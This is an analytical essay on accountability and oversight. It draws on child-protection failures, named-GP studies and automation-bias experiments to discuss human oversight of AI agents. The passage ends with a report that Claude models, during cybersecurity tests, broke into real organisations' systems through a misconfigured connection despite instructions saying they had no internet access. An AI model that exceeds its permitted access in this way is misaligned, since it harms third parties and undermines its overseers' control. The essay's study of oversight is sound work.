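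Bystanders at a street fight can see both the fight and whether anybody has intervened. The agencies dealing with AR had to judge an uncertain danger over nearly five years, mostly without seeing what the others were doing. Their position was closer to that of the students with the intercom. The comparison is limited because social workers and police officers are trained and paid to respond, and their agencies have procedures to follow. The experiments make mutual reliance a plausible explanation for some of what happened before Southport, but they did not test hand-offs.

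### Two people watching one machine

Experiments on shared monitoring are closer to the work of an AI overseer. The danger in them is usually social loafing, which means putting less effort into a task when working with others than when working alone. According to the literature review in *Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations*, an experiment with 140 people in 32 brainstorming teams found that diffusion of responsibility helped explain why larger and more scattered teams loafed more.

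In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), the psychologist Dietlind Cymek had people do several tasks at once, including cross-checking an automated process. Some worked alone and others shared the checking with a partner. Partners who expected the experimenters to judge only the team's result made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even when Cymek combined what both partners had found, the pairs did no better than one person.

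Other participants also had a partner but expected feedback on their own performance. They checked about as carefully as people working alone, and their pairs did better than a single monitor. This is encouraging for naming people, because it suggests that a second person helps as long as each knows that someone will look at her own work. It also suggests that several overseers can work well together if the organisation can tell who checked what.

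The partner can also be a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked students to look for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and half received boards on which a robot had apparently already marked the defects. All saw the same 320 pictures, with 96 defects. The robot marked every defect correctly for the first three-quarters of the task, then missed five in the last quarter. Among the 42 people analysed, those who worked with the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five defects, compared with 4.2 for those who worked alone.

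Both groups took their time and looked at almost the whole of each board. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students with the robot kept searching but paid less attention to what they saw. If so, a manager who checked how long an overseer spent on each decision would notice nothing wrong. Other explanations are possible. The students with the robot may have trusted it, and they had less practice, since they had not needed to find any unmarked defects until the robot began to miss some.

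The robot was still worth having. It marked 91 of the 96 defects, and the students found about two-thirds of the rest, so together they could have caught around 94. A person working alone who found 4.2 in five of every kind of defect would have caught about 81. But the human's contribution shrank on the defects where she was the only safeguard.

The evidence that people loaf when working alongside machines is mixed. Cymek and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people filled gift bags alone, with a person or with a robot. Those with the robot reported the least effort, but they filled as many bags as the others and made no more mistakes. The circuit-board study was also short, and its participants knew they were in an experiment. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*, its researchers say loafing is hard to reproduce when people know someone is watching.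 They expect a larger loss of motivation in long, routine shifts with little feedback, which fairly describes many oversight jobs, but they have not yet tested this in a real workplace.

### Why a second checker can add so little

The usual case for a second checker multiplies the two checkers' miss rates. Suppose one benefits officer misses 20% of an AI agent's wrong refusals. If a second officer also misses 20%, and her mistakes are unrelated to the first officer's, both will miss only 4% of the wrong refusals (0.2 × 0.2). Adding her appears to cut missed errors by four-fifths.

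Now suppose that each officer relaxes because the other is there, and misses 40% of errors. Together they miss 16% (0.4 × 0.4), which is only slightly better than the 20% that one careful officer would miss alone, and the council pays two salaries. If each missed more than about 45%, the pair would do worse than the single officer. A rise from 20% to 40% is realistic, because an officer who normally catches 80% of errors and then catches a quarter fewer, as in Cymek's 2018 experiments, catches 60%.

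Even 16% is optimistic, because the two officers' mistakes are probably related. They have had the same training and see the same screen, so a refusal with a convincing explanation is likely to fool both. If they always missed the same cases, the pair would miss 40%, twice as many as one careful officer. A second checker helps most when they look at different things from the first.

### Provider, integrator, deployer and user

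An AI system in use usually involves several organisations. The housing benefit agent involves its provider and the council, and might also involve an integrator, such as a consultancy that connected it to the council's payslip and tenancy records. Any of the three patterns could then leave the payslip error uncorrected after the update.

The risk may be unassigned. The contracts might cover security and breakdowns but give nobody the job of checking, after an update, that the agent still makes correct decisions. If the agent hasn't broken down, no one is in breach. Or the parties may rely on each other. The provider may test the update on sample payslips and expect the council to try it on real ones, while the council assumes the provider has tested it properly and the consultancy assumes both have.

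A hand-off would look more like Southport. A benefits officer notices some odd refusals and reports them to the provider's help desk. The provider's engineers decide that the payslip data is at fault and forward the report to the consultancy. The consultancy finds that its software has not changed and closes the report. All three have followed their procedures, but the agent is still refusing valid claims.

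Companies already disagree about who answers for such systems. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit in California, Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that screened applicants using Workday's software, and that the software discriminated against him, partly because of his age. Workday replied that its customers make the hiring decisions. In May 2025 the judge allowed Mobley to pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over, but she had not decided whether the software discriminated against anyone. The case shows how bias could be missed if employers trust the provider to have tested for it and the provider trusts employers to check the results.

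The European Union's AI Act assigns all the work on paper but doesn't fully remove that danger, because the deployer and the provider will both monitor the same system, and each will know that the other is doing so. Once the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, the deployer will have to monitor the system in use and tell the provider about serious problems. The provider will have to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. An integrator that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

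The provider and the council cannot stand in for each other, which should limit the loafing but makes each more dependent on the other. The provider knows it has changed the software and may see complaints from 50 councils, but it may have no access to any claimant's payslips. The council has the payslips but may not know about the update. A contract could require the provider to announce each update and the council to check a sample of claims within two days. It could also make whoever reports a fault responsible for it until another named person accepts that responsibility in writing. Otherwise an officer who reports the refusals and gets an automatic reply may believe she has dealt with them, much as Lancashire's police did after each referral to the hub.

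## What happened when one person was named

The argument's second premise is that naming one person makes that person own the risk. Ownership is hard to observe, so researchers have mostly looked for its effects, such as patients who see the same doctor more often or overseers who catch more of a machine's mistakes. Some of the schemes they studied also gave the named person money to spend or a specialist to consult, while others gave them little more than a mention in a letter.

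### Named GPs for older patients

The biggest test comes from health care for older people, a field quite different from child protection. Patients in England register with a general practice, where they can usually see any of several family doctors (GPs). From April 2014, a new national contract required practices to offer every patient aged 75 or over a "named accountable GP". The government hoped these patients would see the same doctor more often (continuity of care) and stay out of hospital.

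*Effect of Named, Accountable GPs on Continuity of Care*, a study plan published before the study, explains that the named GP had to provide continuity, coordinate the patient's health and social care, and make sure the patient received all appropriate services. The practice had to tell the patient who the named GP was, usually by letter. But patients could still see any other GP in the practice, and the letter did not free up appointments. Wise (2016), in *Having a named accountable GP does not improve continuity of care*, reports that practices' core funding rose at the same time from £66 to £74 per patient a year, but this money went to the practice and covered patients of every age.

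The requirement took effect across England at once, so researchers had no unaffected practices to use for comparison. *Effect of a national requirement to introduce named accountable general practitioners* (Barker, Lloyd and Steventon, 2016) instead compared patients on either side of the age limit, a method called regression discontinuity. People who have just turned 75 are much like people who are about to, because health tends to get worse with age but doesn't suddenly change on a birthday. In the study's data, however, the chance of having a named GP jumped from 3.5% just below the age limit to 79.8% just above it.

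The researchers in effect plot continuity of care against patients' ages, then draw one line through the patients under 75 and another through those over 75. If named GPs improve continuity, the second line should start higher than the first one ends. If the lines meet, the data show no effect from having a named GP.

A step between the lines would be slightly smaller than the effect, because some patients over 75 still had no named GP and a few under 75 already had one. To correct for this, researchers divide the step by the jump in the share of patients with a named GP, which was 76.3 percentage points. A step of 0.01 would mean an effect of about 0.013 (0.01 ÷ 0.763) on the patients who got a named GP because of the rule.

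Barker and colleagues at the Health Foundation, a charity, studied records for 255,469 patients at 200 practices. They measured continuity as the share of a patient's contacts that were with the GP the patient saw most. A patient with five contacts, three of them with the same GP, would score 0.6. The estimated effect of having a named GP on this score was 0.00, with a margin of error from −0.01 to 0.02. Even at the top of that range, patients would have had only two more contacts in every hundred with the GP they saw most. Patients with a named GP also did not see GPs more often or get more referrals to specialists.

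The study covered only the first nine months, which the Department of Health told Pulse, a magazine for GPs, was too short for the benefits to appear. A doctors' representative told the same magazine that the scheme was now "an evidence based policy failure". By then the government had extended the right to a named GP to patients of all ages. The study's method also measures the effect only on people close to 75, and a named doctor might matter more to a frail 84-year-old.

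*The impact of a named GP scheme on continuity of care* (Tammes, Payne and colleagues, 2019) deals with both objections. The study followed 27,500 patients at 139 practices from two years before the scheme began until two years after, and compared those who were 75 or over throughout with those who were under 75 throughout. Continuity scores ran from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the patient always saw the same GP. The average fell from 0.434 to 0.403 in the older group and from 0.422 to 0.397 in the younger one, and the difference between the two falls was small enough to be chance. Continuity was getting worse in both groups, and having a named GP did not slow the decline. Practices can't have simply ignored the rule, since by April 2016 they had recorded telling 97% of the older patients who their named GP was.

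In the older group, the share of patients with at least one emergency hospital admission rose from 19.9% to 26.2%, and after adjustment the odds increased about 19% more than in the younger group. This doesn't show that named GPs caused the extra admissions, because everyone was two years older in the second period, and two years probably make more difference at 80 than at 70. But there is no sign of the reduction the government wanted.

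Neither study measured whether the doctors felt responsible for their named patients. A GP could have taken charge of someone's care by reading every hospital letter and ringing the district nurse, without the patient seeing her any more often. Tammes and colleagues could not tell from the records which GP was the named one. So the studies are strong evidence that naming a GP did not change whom patients saw, but weaker evidence that it did not change who took responsibility. Still, doctors who had taken charge would probably have wanted to see these patients themselves. *Having a named GP doesn't improve older patients' continuity of care* (Mahase, 2019) reports that the Bristol researchers who ran the second study said the relationship between patient and doctor is more complex than the scheme allowed for.

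The obvious explanation is that the scheme didn't change how practices worked day to day. A patient who rang on Monday morning presumably still got whichever doctor was free. The Health Foundation suggests that changing what receptionists do and dividing large practices into small teams of doctors who cover for each other might work better. Either would change which doctor the patient gets. A council that names a benefits officer as overseer of its AI agent could make the same mistake if complaints about the agent still go to whoever answers the help desk.

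### Lead professionals with a budget

An earlier English scheme tried to give named people some real power. A lead professional is the practitioner who coordinates the help that several agencies give a child or family. In the mid-2000s the role was meant for children who needed help from more than one service but whose problems were not serious enough for children's social care. The lead professional was the family's single point of contact and made sure that the agreed help arrived and that services did not overlap. In early evaluations, practitioners liked the idea but could find the responsibility daunting and were not always clear about their main tasks.

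In 2006 the government set up 16 pilots in which lead professionals also held a budget. A lead who thought a boy needed a mentor could pay for one instead of asking another agency to provide one. Walker, Donaldson and colleagues (2009) evaluated the pilots in *Budget Holding Lead Professional Pilots in Multi-Agency Children's Services in England*. They wanted to run a randomised trial but could not, so they compared the pilots with two areas, Shropshire and Swindon, where lead professionals had no budget. Children in both groups had a named lead, so the study tested the effect of giving that person a budget and can't show whether naming one helped.

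Budget-holding was no more or less cost-effective than ordinary lead professional work. The number of teenagers out of education, employment and training fell in the pilot areas, but national trends fully explained the drop. Families were pleased with what the leads bought for them and described small improvements in children's behaviour, though Walker and colleagues found no evidence that the improvements would last.

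Most of the leads never really had a budget, so the pilots are weak evidence against giving a named person one. The pilots were supposed to pool the agencies' main budgets and let the lead professional commission a whole package of services. Most instead used the government's start-up money to create a small extra fund, which practitioners could draw on for things like household goods, childcare and unpaid bills. The main budgets mostly stayed where they were. Leads rarely had personal authority over the money, received very little training, and were largely unaware of what the government had intended.

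In the summer of 2007 the government asked the pilots to try again. A few practitioners in seven of them took on a role closer to the original one, with six months left to show results. They did no better than ordinary lead professionals at improving poor school attendance. Walker and colleagues describe their evaluation as "severely compromised" and say they could not fully test the idea.

The pilots showed that it is difficult to give a lead professional real control of a budget. The 16 areas had volunteered or been chosen to do this, and had money and outside support, but they mostly didn't manage it in two years. Some of the managers admitted afterwards that it had been a step too far when children's services were already going through a major reorganisation. Because the areas mostly didn't hand over control, the pilots provide little evidence about what a lead professional could achieve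 with it.

This is discouraging for anyone who plans to name an overseer now and give her the necessary powers later. Putting a name on a form takes an afternoon, but moving money or decisions from one part of an organisation to another takes years, and the people who have them now may not want to give them up.

### Scotland's named person

Scotland tried to give every child a named person by law. Under the Children and Young People (Scotland) Act 2014, this would usually have been a health visitor before the child started school and a head teacher or other senior teacher afterwards. The named person would have advised the child and parents, helped them get services, and raised concerns with other agencies. Public bodies would also have had a duty to tell the named person anything they knew that was likely to be relevant to the child's wellbeing. English GPs got nothing comparable to this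 duty, which was aimed at the failing that serious case reviews mention most.

The Highland council area had already begun piloting the idea in 2006. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh evaluated the pilot and reported that agencies worked together better and duplicated less of each other's work. But Highland introduced the named person along with a shared way of assessing children, a single plan for each child, and a lead professional for more complicated cases, so the researchers could not separate the effect of naming someone from the effects of the other changes.

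The national scheme was due to start at the end of August 2016, but the UK Supreme Court blocked it that July in *Christian Institute v Lord Advocate*. The judges accepted that the scheme's aim was legitimate but found its rules on sharing information incompatible with the right to respect for private and family life. The rules were too unclear for families to know when officials could pass on confidential information about them, and had too few safeguards. The Scottish Government spent three years trying to repair the law, but a panel of experts concluded that it could not write a binding code of practice that staff would find workable. In September 2019 ministers abandoned the statutory scheme. Councils and health boards can still provide a named person under national guidance, without the powers in the 2014 Act.

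Because the legal duty never came into force, no one knows whether it would have protected children. Its history does show that a scheme can fail because the named person has no clear legal basis for seeing the information she needs, even when judges don't object to naming her. An overseer checking an AI agent's refusals needs a clear legal basis too, because she has to read claimants' payslips and tenancy records.

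### Two leads and a team

England's latest reform divides the work. Ten council areas began trialling it between December 2023 and July 2024, under the Families First for Children pathfinder. The pathfinder grew partly out of the Child Safeguarding Practice Review Panel's national review of the murders of two young children, Arthur Labinjo-Hughes and Star Hobson.

Each family has a family help lead practitioner, who coordinates support and is meant to stay with the family if its problems get worse. When someone suspects that a child is suffering significant harm, a lead child protection practitioner joins in. She is an experienced specialist who oversees decisions about protecting the child and has no caseload of her own. She works in a multi-agency child protection team, in which social care, police, health and other staff share information and make these decisions together. The family's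 lead therefore has much more support than the named GP had, with a specialist to consult and a team that can access other agencies' records.

Verian and National Children's Bureau's *Families first for children pathfinder Phase 2 implementation and process evaluation report* (July 2026) gives interim findings from five of the ten areas. In March 2026, researchers interviewed 14 families and 19 senior leads (managers in councils, the police, health and education). The family's lead was the best-established part of the reform. Families liked having one person who knew their situation, so they did not have to repeat it. One parent said their son, who has ADHD and copes badly with new people, had seen the same worker throughout and was slowly starting to answer her questions.

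Other agencies were reluctant to take the role. Nearly all the leads worked in children's social care, although in principle a school nurse or a teacher can be the family's lead. Schools and health services said they had no spare capacity and saw the role as extra work. They were also unsure who would be accountable and carry the risk. A manager in education spoke of "a lot of angst" about the idea. This counts against the second premise, because it suggests that people who understand what ownership involves may refuse the title.

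Some managers were also confused about who decides. In some areas they could say clearly when the child protection specialist should take the lead, but in others they were unsure whether the specialist took over the case, visited the family, or only gave advice. Some did not know how accountability worked when a whole team had discussed a decision but children's social care was still legally responsible for it. National bodies raised a similar question about when the specialist should step into a case heading for a section 47 enquiry. The government has since published new guidance and standards for the specialists, which may have settled some of this.

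These findings come from people with reasons to be positive. The councils chose the managers and helped to find the families. The researchers had hoped to interview 20 families, but many did not reply or missed their appointments, and those who took part may well have been the more contented ones. The findings do not yet include the views of frontline staff. Some national bodies also warned of a "hangover effect", in which families respond well at first because they remember a friendlier, less formal service, and may change their minds once they realise the council's legal powers have not changed.

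The interviews can't show whether children are safer. The first statistical estimates of the pathfinder's impact were due in autumn 2026 at the earliest, and none seems to have appeared by early December. As with named GPs, the government did not wait to find out whether the scheme worked. It began extending the model to all of England in April 2025 and has allocated £2.4 billion to it over three years.

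### One person, two people or a team

The pathfinder offers some support for having one person whom everybody knows. A worker who has visited a family for a year can tell when something has changed, and a benefits officer who has watched an AI agent for a year knows how many refusals to expect on a Monday. But staff also get used to neglect when they have known a family for a long time. A manager in one pathfinder area described specialists who offer to join a visit and give a second opinion on the state of the home. They have not watched it deteriorate, so they may notice what the regular visitor has stopped seeing.

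The specialist is useful because she brings something the family's lead doesn't have. Adding a second person to do the same job seems to help much less. *Check the box!*, a paper on AI in recruitment, reports that Skitka and colleagues compared two-person crews with individuals in a flight simulator and found the crews just as likely to go along with the automation's mistakes. The experiments on shared monitoring also found that a partner can add little unless each person expects someone to look at her own work.

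Multi-agency teams are good at gathering information but less reliable at making decisions. Where these teams were well established, managers said they could quickly get information from other agencies that used to take several days to put together. But the agencies that met about the Southport attacker in December 2019 still had no lead a month later. Such a team needs someone whose job is to make the decision when the discussion ends.

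Dividing the work also creates a boundary, and most of the confusion in the pathfinder is there. The family's lead handles support and the specialist handles danger, so the hardest cases are those where nobody is sure yet whether a child is in danger. The same problem would arise with an AI system. A council might ask the benefits officer to watch the agent from day to day and a software specialist to investigate faults. If refusals rose by 15% one week, the officer might leave it to the specialist, while the specialist waited for someone to report a fault.

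The council could avoid this by naming one person for each decision. The officer could be allowed to pause the agent whenever she was worried, without anyone's agreement, and the specialist could decide when it was safe to restart. If they disagreed about whether there was a fault, the agent would stay paused. Two people would then oversee the system, but nobody would have to work out during a problem whose decision it was. However, a nervous officer might pause the agent too often and leave claimants waiting, so the council would have to be able to process claims by hand for a few days.

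This seems better than a single overseer wherever the organisation can afford it, though the evidence is limited. No one has compared children's outcomes under one lead, two leads and a team. For a small council with one simple system, a second specialist may cost more than the errors she would prevent.

### Does being accountable make people check?

Schemes like these change several things at once, and their results depend on how well each area carries them out. In a laboratory, researchers can keep the task the same and change only what people expect to answer for.

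The task is often a simulated flight. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka describes an experiment with 80 students. They followed a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button when a gauge went into the red or the plane passed a marked point. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do, but it failed to announce six events out of 100. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of those six, compared with 0.2 for students without it.

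The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.9 of them, even though the experimenters had told them that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map never were. The students also underestimated the aid, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. They knew they should check its instructions but often didn't, so reminding overseers that machines make mistakes may not be enough to make them check more.

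*The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) was among the first studies to test whether holding people accountable reduces this bias. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published a larger flight-simulator experiment that made people accountable for particular parts of their work. According to *Check the box!* (2023), people relied less blindly on the automation when they were responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Failing to check the automation makes both of these worse, but it doesn't slow down a benefits officer who is clearing claims.

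Professional pilots responded differently. In a 1998 study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance, but those who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. This study comes closer than any other here to testing the second premise, though it was small, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

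*Check the box!* reports a newer experiment in which people chose job applicants with help from an AI dashboard. Some received general information about the system, some also learned that it could make errors, and others learned that they were responsible for the decision. People who checked more chose better applicants. The warning about errors made people check more, but telling them they were responsible did not, which surprised the researchers.

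This result and the 2000 experiment may be compatible, because reading in the instructions that you are responsible is different from expecting somebody to look at your decisions. An organisation that writes an overseer's name in a register is doing roughly the first. A warning about errors would plausibly help too, since it gives people something to look for. The flight-crew experiment supports this, because people who had learned about automation bias did better than people who were only prompted to verify the system's output. But Skitka's students were also warned and still made many mistakes, so how specific the warning is may matter.

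Accountability may be most useful when the system is unreliable. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes an experiment in which 52 students had to tell friends from enemies in a simulated battle, using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more mistakes, but the difference disappeared among students who were held accountable. An AI agent that is right 99% of the time is a much harder test, because an overseer can check a hundred decisions and find only one mistake.

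It also matters who the overseer answers to. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, note that accountable people generally put in more effort and decide better, but may decide worse when they try to guess what the person they answer to wants. If the benefits officer reports to a finance director who has staked his reputation on the agent, she may become skilled at justifying its refusals.

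All this rests on a small body of research. Wilkins, in a thesis at Arizona State University, found surprisingly little work on accountability that involved automation. Most of the experiments used students, who did an unfamiliar task for an hour or two and had no career at stake. None followed an overseer into her second year in the job, when she has repeatedly explained her decisions to the same manager and he may have stopped asking difficult questions.

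On this evidence, the second premise is false if naming someone only gives her a title, but plausible if somebody competent regularly examines the quality of her decisions. A manager could pick 20 of the agent's decisions each month, including some that the officer let stand, and ask her how she knew they were right. He could also slip in a few claims that he knows the agent got wrong, such as one where it read a monthly payslip as a weekly one, and see whether she catches the errors.

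## Information that does not reach the overseer

An overseer who accepts the job, and expects someone to examine her work, still can't act on what she doesn't know. The argument's third premise is that the information reaches her. Serious case reviews suggest that it often doesn't, but their usual complaint, that agencies failed to share information, covers at least six different failures:

- nobody records the fact
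- somebody records it but doesn't send it
- the recipient doesn't open it
- the recipient reads it but doesn't grasp what it means in the sender's profession
- nobody combines it with other facts
- it gets lost when the case changes hands.

These six failures need different remedies. A better database does not help if nobody entered the fact, and requiring staff to send each other more reports may leave more of them unopened. All six, or something close to them, occurred in the case of Sara Sharif.

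### What the agencies knew about Sara Sharif

Sara was ten when her father and stepmother murdered her in Woking, Surrey, in August 2023, after at least two years of abuse. The local agencies commissioned a review from Jane Wonnacott, a former senior social worker, and Russell Wate, a former homicide detective, and it came out in November 2025. The Transparency Project (2025), which explains the family courts to the public, sets out the review's eight findings and 15 recommendations.

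The police had heard allegations against Sara Sharif's father, Urfan Sharif, years before she was born. The table below draws on a chronology in *Sara Sharif*, a summary by the safeguarding training company SSS Learning. Details of her last months come from the BBC's *Council visited wrong home before Sara Sharif's murder* and Schools Week's *Sara Sharif*.

| Date | What agencies knew | What happened next |
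|---|---|---|
| 2007–2011 | Police had allegations that Sharif had falsely imprisoned women. Medical examinations found bruises on Sara's older half-sibling. | Social care put the children on a protection plan, closed it without evidence that he had changed, and soon needed a second one. |
| 2013–2015 | Social care and the family court knew of allegations that both parents had hurt the half-sibling. | The council twice planned to remove Sara and twice changed its plan. The court finally placed her with her mother and restricted her father to supervised contact. |
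| 2016–2017 | Staff on a domestic abuse programme learned of serious incidents. Sharif did not complete the programme. | Nobody added this to Sara's main record, and the council closed her case. |
| 2018 | Home-Start, a family support charity, began working with the family. | It did not know the family's history. |
| 2019 | Cafcass, which advises the family courts about children, pointed out Sharif's history of domestic abuse. | A social worker wrote a report for the court without fully reviewing the council's files. The court placed Sara with her father and stepmother. |
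| March 2023 | The school saw three bruises on Sara's face. Police and social care both had records of her father's violence. | Social care did not check with the police or consult the school, and took no further action. |
| April 2023 | The school knew the family's new address and put it on a form for the council. | The home education team's computer system kept the old address. |
| 7 August 2023 | The team went to the old address and realised its mistake. | It planned to try again in September. Sara died the next day. |

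Nobody at the time saw all the information in the table. The table also leaves out all the other children the same agencies had worrying information about, most of whom were never in this much danger.

### How the information went missing

Some facts never got into any record. Sara's neighbours heard things that worried them, but the BBC's *Lack of trust and racism concerns* reports that they were reluctant to tell anyone because they feared being called racist. Councils can also fail to record a problem that affects a whole group of children. A Schools Week article quotes the Children's Commissioner for England as saying that around half of councils have no figure for how many home-educated children are subject to child protection enquiries. Surrey at first seemed to be one of them, but produced the figure after journalists contacted it for comment.

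Other facts stayed in the records where they were first written. According to Clarke, in *Damning report into Sara Sharif 'covered up by council'*, the family court required Sharif to attend a programme for perpetrators of domestic abuse, and he went to eight of the 26 sessions. A report from the programme contained evidence of extensive abuse, but it never reached Sara's main record, where the next social worker would have looked.

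By March 2023 the council had plenty of files about Sara's family, but the review found that "there was no time to explore this in depth". Earlier social workers had in effect written those files for whoever dealt with Sara next, and that person never read them properly. Similarly, nobody opened a school file on the Southport attacker until after the attack.

The domestic abuse programme also shows how professionals can misread a fact from outside their field. Someone who runs such a programme knows that a man can attend every session without changing. Other professionals assumed that attending was enough, and they took Sharif's word that he had finished.

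Hookings reports a similar misunderstanding in *More could have been done to help Shay Kang*. Shay was ten when her mother, who had paranoid schizophrenia, killed her in 2024. Her mother had taken her out of school the year before, and the school told police and social workers that it was worried. The reviewers saw no sign of "independent thinking about why the school were so concerned". An attempt to arrange a multi-agency discussion then stalled because the panel that dealt with school attendance needed the parent's consent. The other agencies seem to have treated the school's worry about a child as an attendance problem. But the reviewers found no evidence that the mother had intended violence, so understanding the school's concerns better might not have saved Shay.

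In Sara's case, the failure to combine facts was probably most harmful in March 2023, when school staff contacted social care about her bruises, one of them the size of a golf ball. They had also noticed that a bubbly girl had become quiet and was pulling her hijab down over her face. Social care graded the request amber, which gave it 24 hours to decide what to do. Sara had told the school that a sibling punched her, while her father told a social worker that she had marks from machinery used on her as a premature baby. Nobody considered the fresh bruise, the incompatible explanations, the change in Sara and her father's violence together, although they all suggested abuse, even allowing for the fact that children do get bruises and many families with an old police record are now safe.

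The council had closed the case in 2017, so when Sharif sought custody in 2019, an inexperienced social worker had to reconstruct its history for the court and left out vital information. The judge happened to have sat on the earlier hearings, but nobody reminded her of some key facts, such as that Sharif was supposed to complete the programme before he could see his children unsupervised. An organisation that keeps the same overseer for years should likewise not assume that the overseer remembers everything.

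### Why the right address was not enough

Sara's parents told her school on 17 April 2023 that they would educate her at home. Surrey's policy was to offer a home visit within ten days and keep the child on the school roll until someone had visited. Surrey first attempted a visit 16 weeks after the parents told the school, but went to the wrong house.

Nobody saw Sara on 7 August because the staff had bad information about her address. They later learned the correct address, but the next visit was still not due until September. They had not received the information that made the visit urgent, so they presumably thought they were late for a routine visit and did not know that a child was in danger.

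Her parents could also have refused to let them in. According to Surrey County Council's *Children, Families, Lifelong Learning and Culture Select Committee* (2025), the minutes of a meeting about the review, families do not have to accept these visits. In the previous year 34% accepted, 28% agreed but did not attend, and 38% declined. The reviewers still thought that the abuse would probably have come to light if staff had followed the proper procedures. That seems reasonable, because a refusal in April, a month after the bruises, would have been a warning to anyone who knew about the bruises.

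According to The Independent, the review found that no "one specific malfunction" caused Sara's death. A senior council official told the committee that judgement, systems, capacity, culture and supervision had all failed. More may emerge at the inquest, which had not yet taken place in September 2026. That month, Marinko (2026) reported in *Coroner rejects anonymity request ahead of 10-year-old's murder inquest* that three council employees had asked not to be named at the inquest.

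The case still counts heavily against the third premise, though it also suggests how to repair it. The social worker who handled the March referral could have learned about Sharif's violence from the police, the council's own files or both, but the information would not have reached anyone who just waited for it. A named person may well do better than a series of strangers, but only if her job includes asking for information and she has time to do it.

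### Families who move

Several of these failures can happen at once when a family moves to another area. The old council keeps the records, and the new one may not know they exist. During the move, each council may think the other is responsible.

The Child Safeguarding Practice Review Panel's *Protecting all vulnerable babies better*, a national review published in February 2026, has a chapter on families who move. The review followed the death of Victoria Marten, a newborn whose parents were hiding her from the authorities. Family Law reports that the Panel called for formal processes for transferring information, shared chronologies and clearly defined responsibilities. The Panel also found that agencies often know about several risks to a family but don't always assess or manage them together.

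A formal process should mean that the records get sent. A shared chronology makes it easier to connect facts from different places, such as a bruise in one county and a missed appointment in another. Clear responsibilities settle who handles the case while the family is between homes. But all three measures depend on the first council knowing that the family has left, and preferably where it has gone. Parents who are hiding a baby are unlikely to tell the council where they are going, so these measures will probably work best for the families that agencies are least worried about.

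### Hubs, databases and a number for every child

A multi-agency hub brings social workers, police and health staff together, so that checking a family's history can take one conversation. Surrey's front door for referrals receives about 5,000 contacts a month, or more than 160 a day, too many for staff to read every family's file from the beginning. Managers now tell staff to put cross-checking ahead of speed. Surrey County Council's *Independent review by Surrey Safeguarding Children Partnership* says that children's records now always include a summary of previous work. This addresses the lack of time in March 2023, because a busy social worker can read one page but not ten years of notes. It also gives whoever writes the summary a lot of influence over what the next reader will know.

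The reviewers want a stricter rule that would require agencies to hold a strategy discussion whenever a child has bruising that suggests physical abuse. In this formal meeting, the agencies share what they know and decide what to do. Such a rule seems more useful than general advice to share information, because staff must hold the discussion even if the parent is charming and they have no particular suspicion, and the police learn that somebody needs their records.

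Dickens and colleagues warned that shared databases can give false reassurance. Sara's old address, for example, looked just as official on the home education team's screen as the new one would have. A blank entry can mislead too. In 2019 checks with the family's GP came back blank, which could mean that nothing was wrong or that nobody had written anything down. Surrey's current system can show a child's whole family and how its members are related, but a director told councillors that it relies on staff to keep it up to date.

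The government's main legal remedy is the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill, which Parliament was still considering when the Surrey review came out. As introduced, the bill would require agencies to share information relevant to a child's welfare and let ministers choose a single identifier for agencies to use in each child's records. Councils currently collect unique identifiers inconsistently, one of several barriers to sharing data covered in the Local Government Association's national survey of councils, *Data and digital maturity in children's social care* (2026).

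An identifier helps computers match records about the same child, which matters when families move or agencies spell a name differently. It would probably have done little for Sara in March 2023, because the council knew who she was and the missing police information was about her father. A duty to share might have helped more, since the reviewers found that staff were unsure what they were allowed to ask for or pass on. But people can only volunteer information if they know somebody needs it, and nobody had told the police that a social worker was assessing Sara's bruises.

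The reviewers also suggest exploring "digital and AI solutions" to help staff assess information. A tool that pulled the important facts out of a long file could be valuable, but it would also need an overseer who knew what it had left out.

### When the social worker changes

In December 2025 a councillor asked Surrey's officials which of their past weaknesses was now the greatest risk. They named staff turnover, because good practice doesn't last when the people who have learned it keep leaving. They said turnover was considerably lower than in 2023 and permanent staff made up 74% of social workers, up from less than half. The review had not singled out turnover as a cause of what happened to Sara.

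These figures show how stable the workforce is, not what a child loses when her social worker leaves. If one social worker in five left each year, a child whose case stayed open for five years would have about a one in three chance of keeping the same social worker throughout (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Families in the pathfinder areas valued continuity, and it is probably worth having, but a council that can't guarantee it needs good handovers.

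The committee suggested that every closed case should have a clear and accurate summary for handover, particularly where the council had first asked the court to remove a child but ended up with a supervision order. From the order alone, the next social worker can learn what the court decided, but not that the council had originally sought removal, or why. This change from removal to supervision happened twice in Sara's case, and someone who knew only the outcome might have concluded that concerns about the family had been moderate and had since been resolved.

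### Four AI incidents and who knew what

Much the same can happen at a company that builds AI systems and records everything they do. In September 2026, Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, a model had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error in test environments built by an outside partner gave it access.

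Anthropic apparently didn't know that the connection was open. The models had plenty of evidence that it was, but their instructions contradicted that evidence. The organisations they broke into didn't know that a test was going on. Nobody had told the models which systems were part of the exercise, so their instructions lacked the most important boundary.

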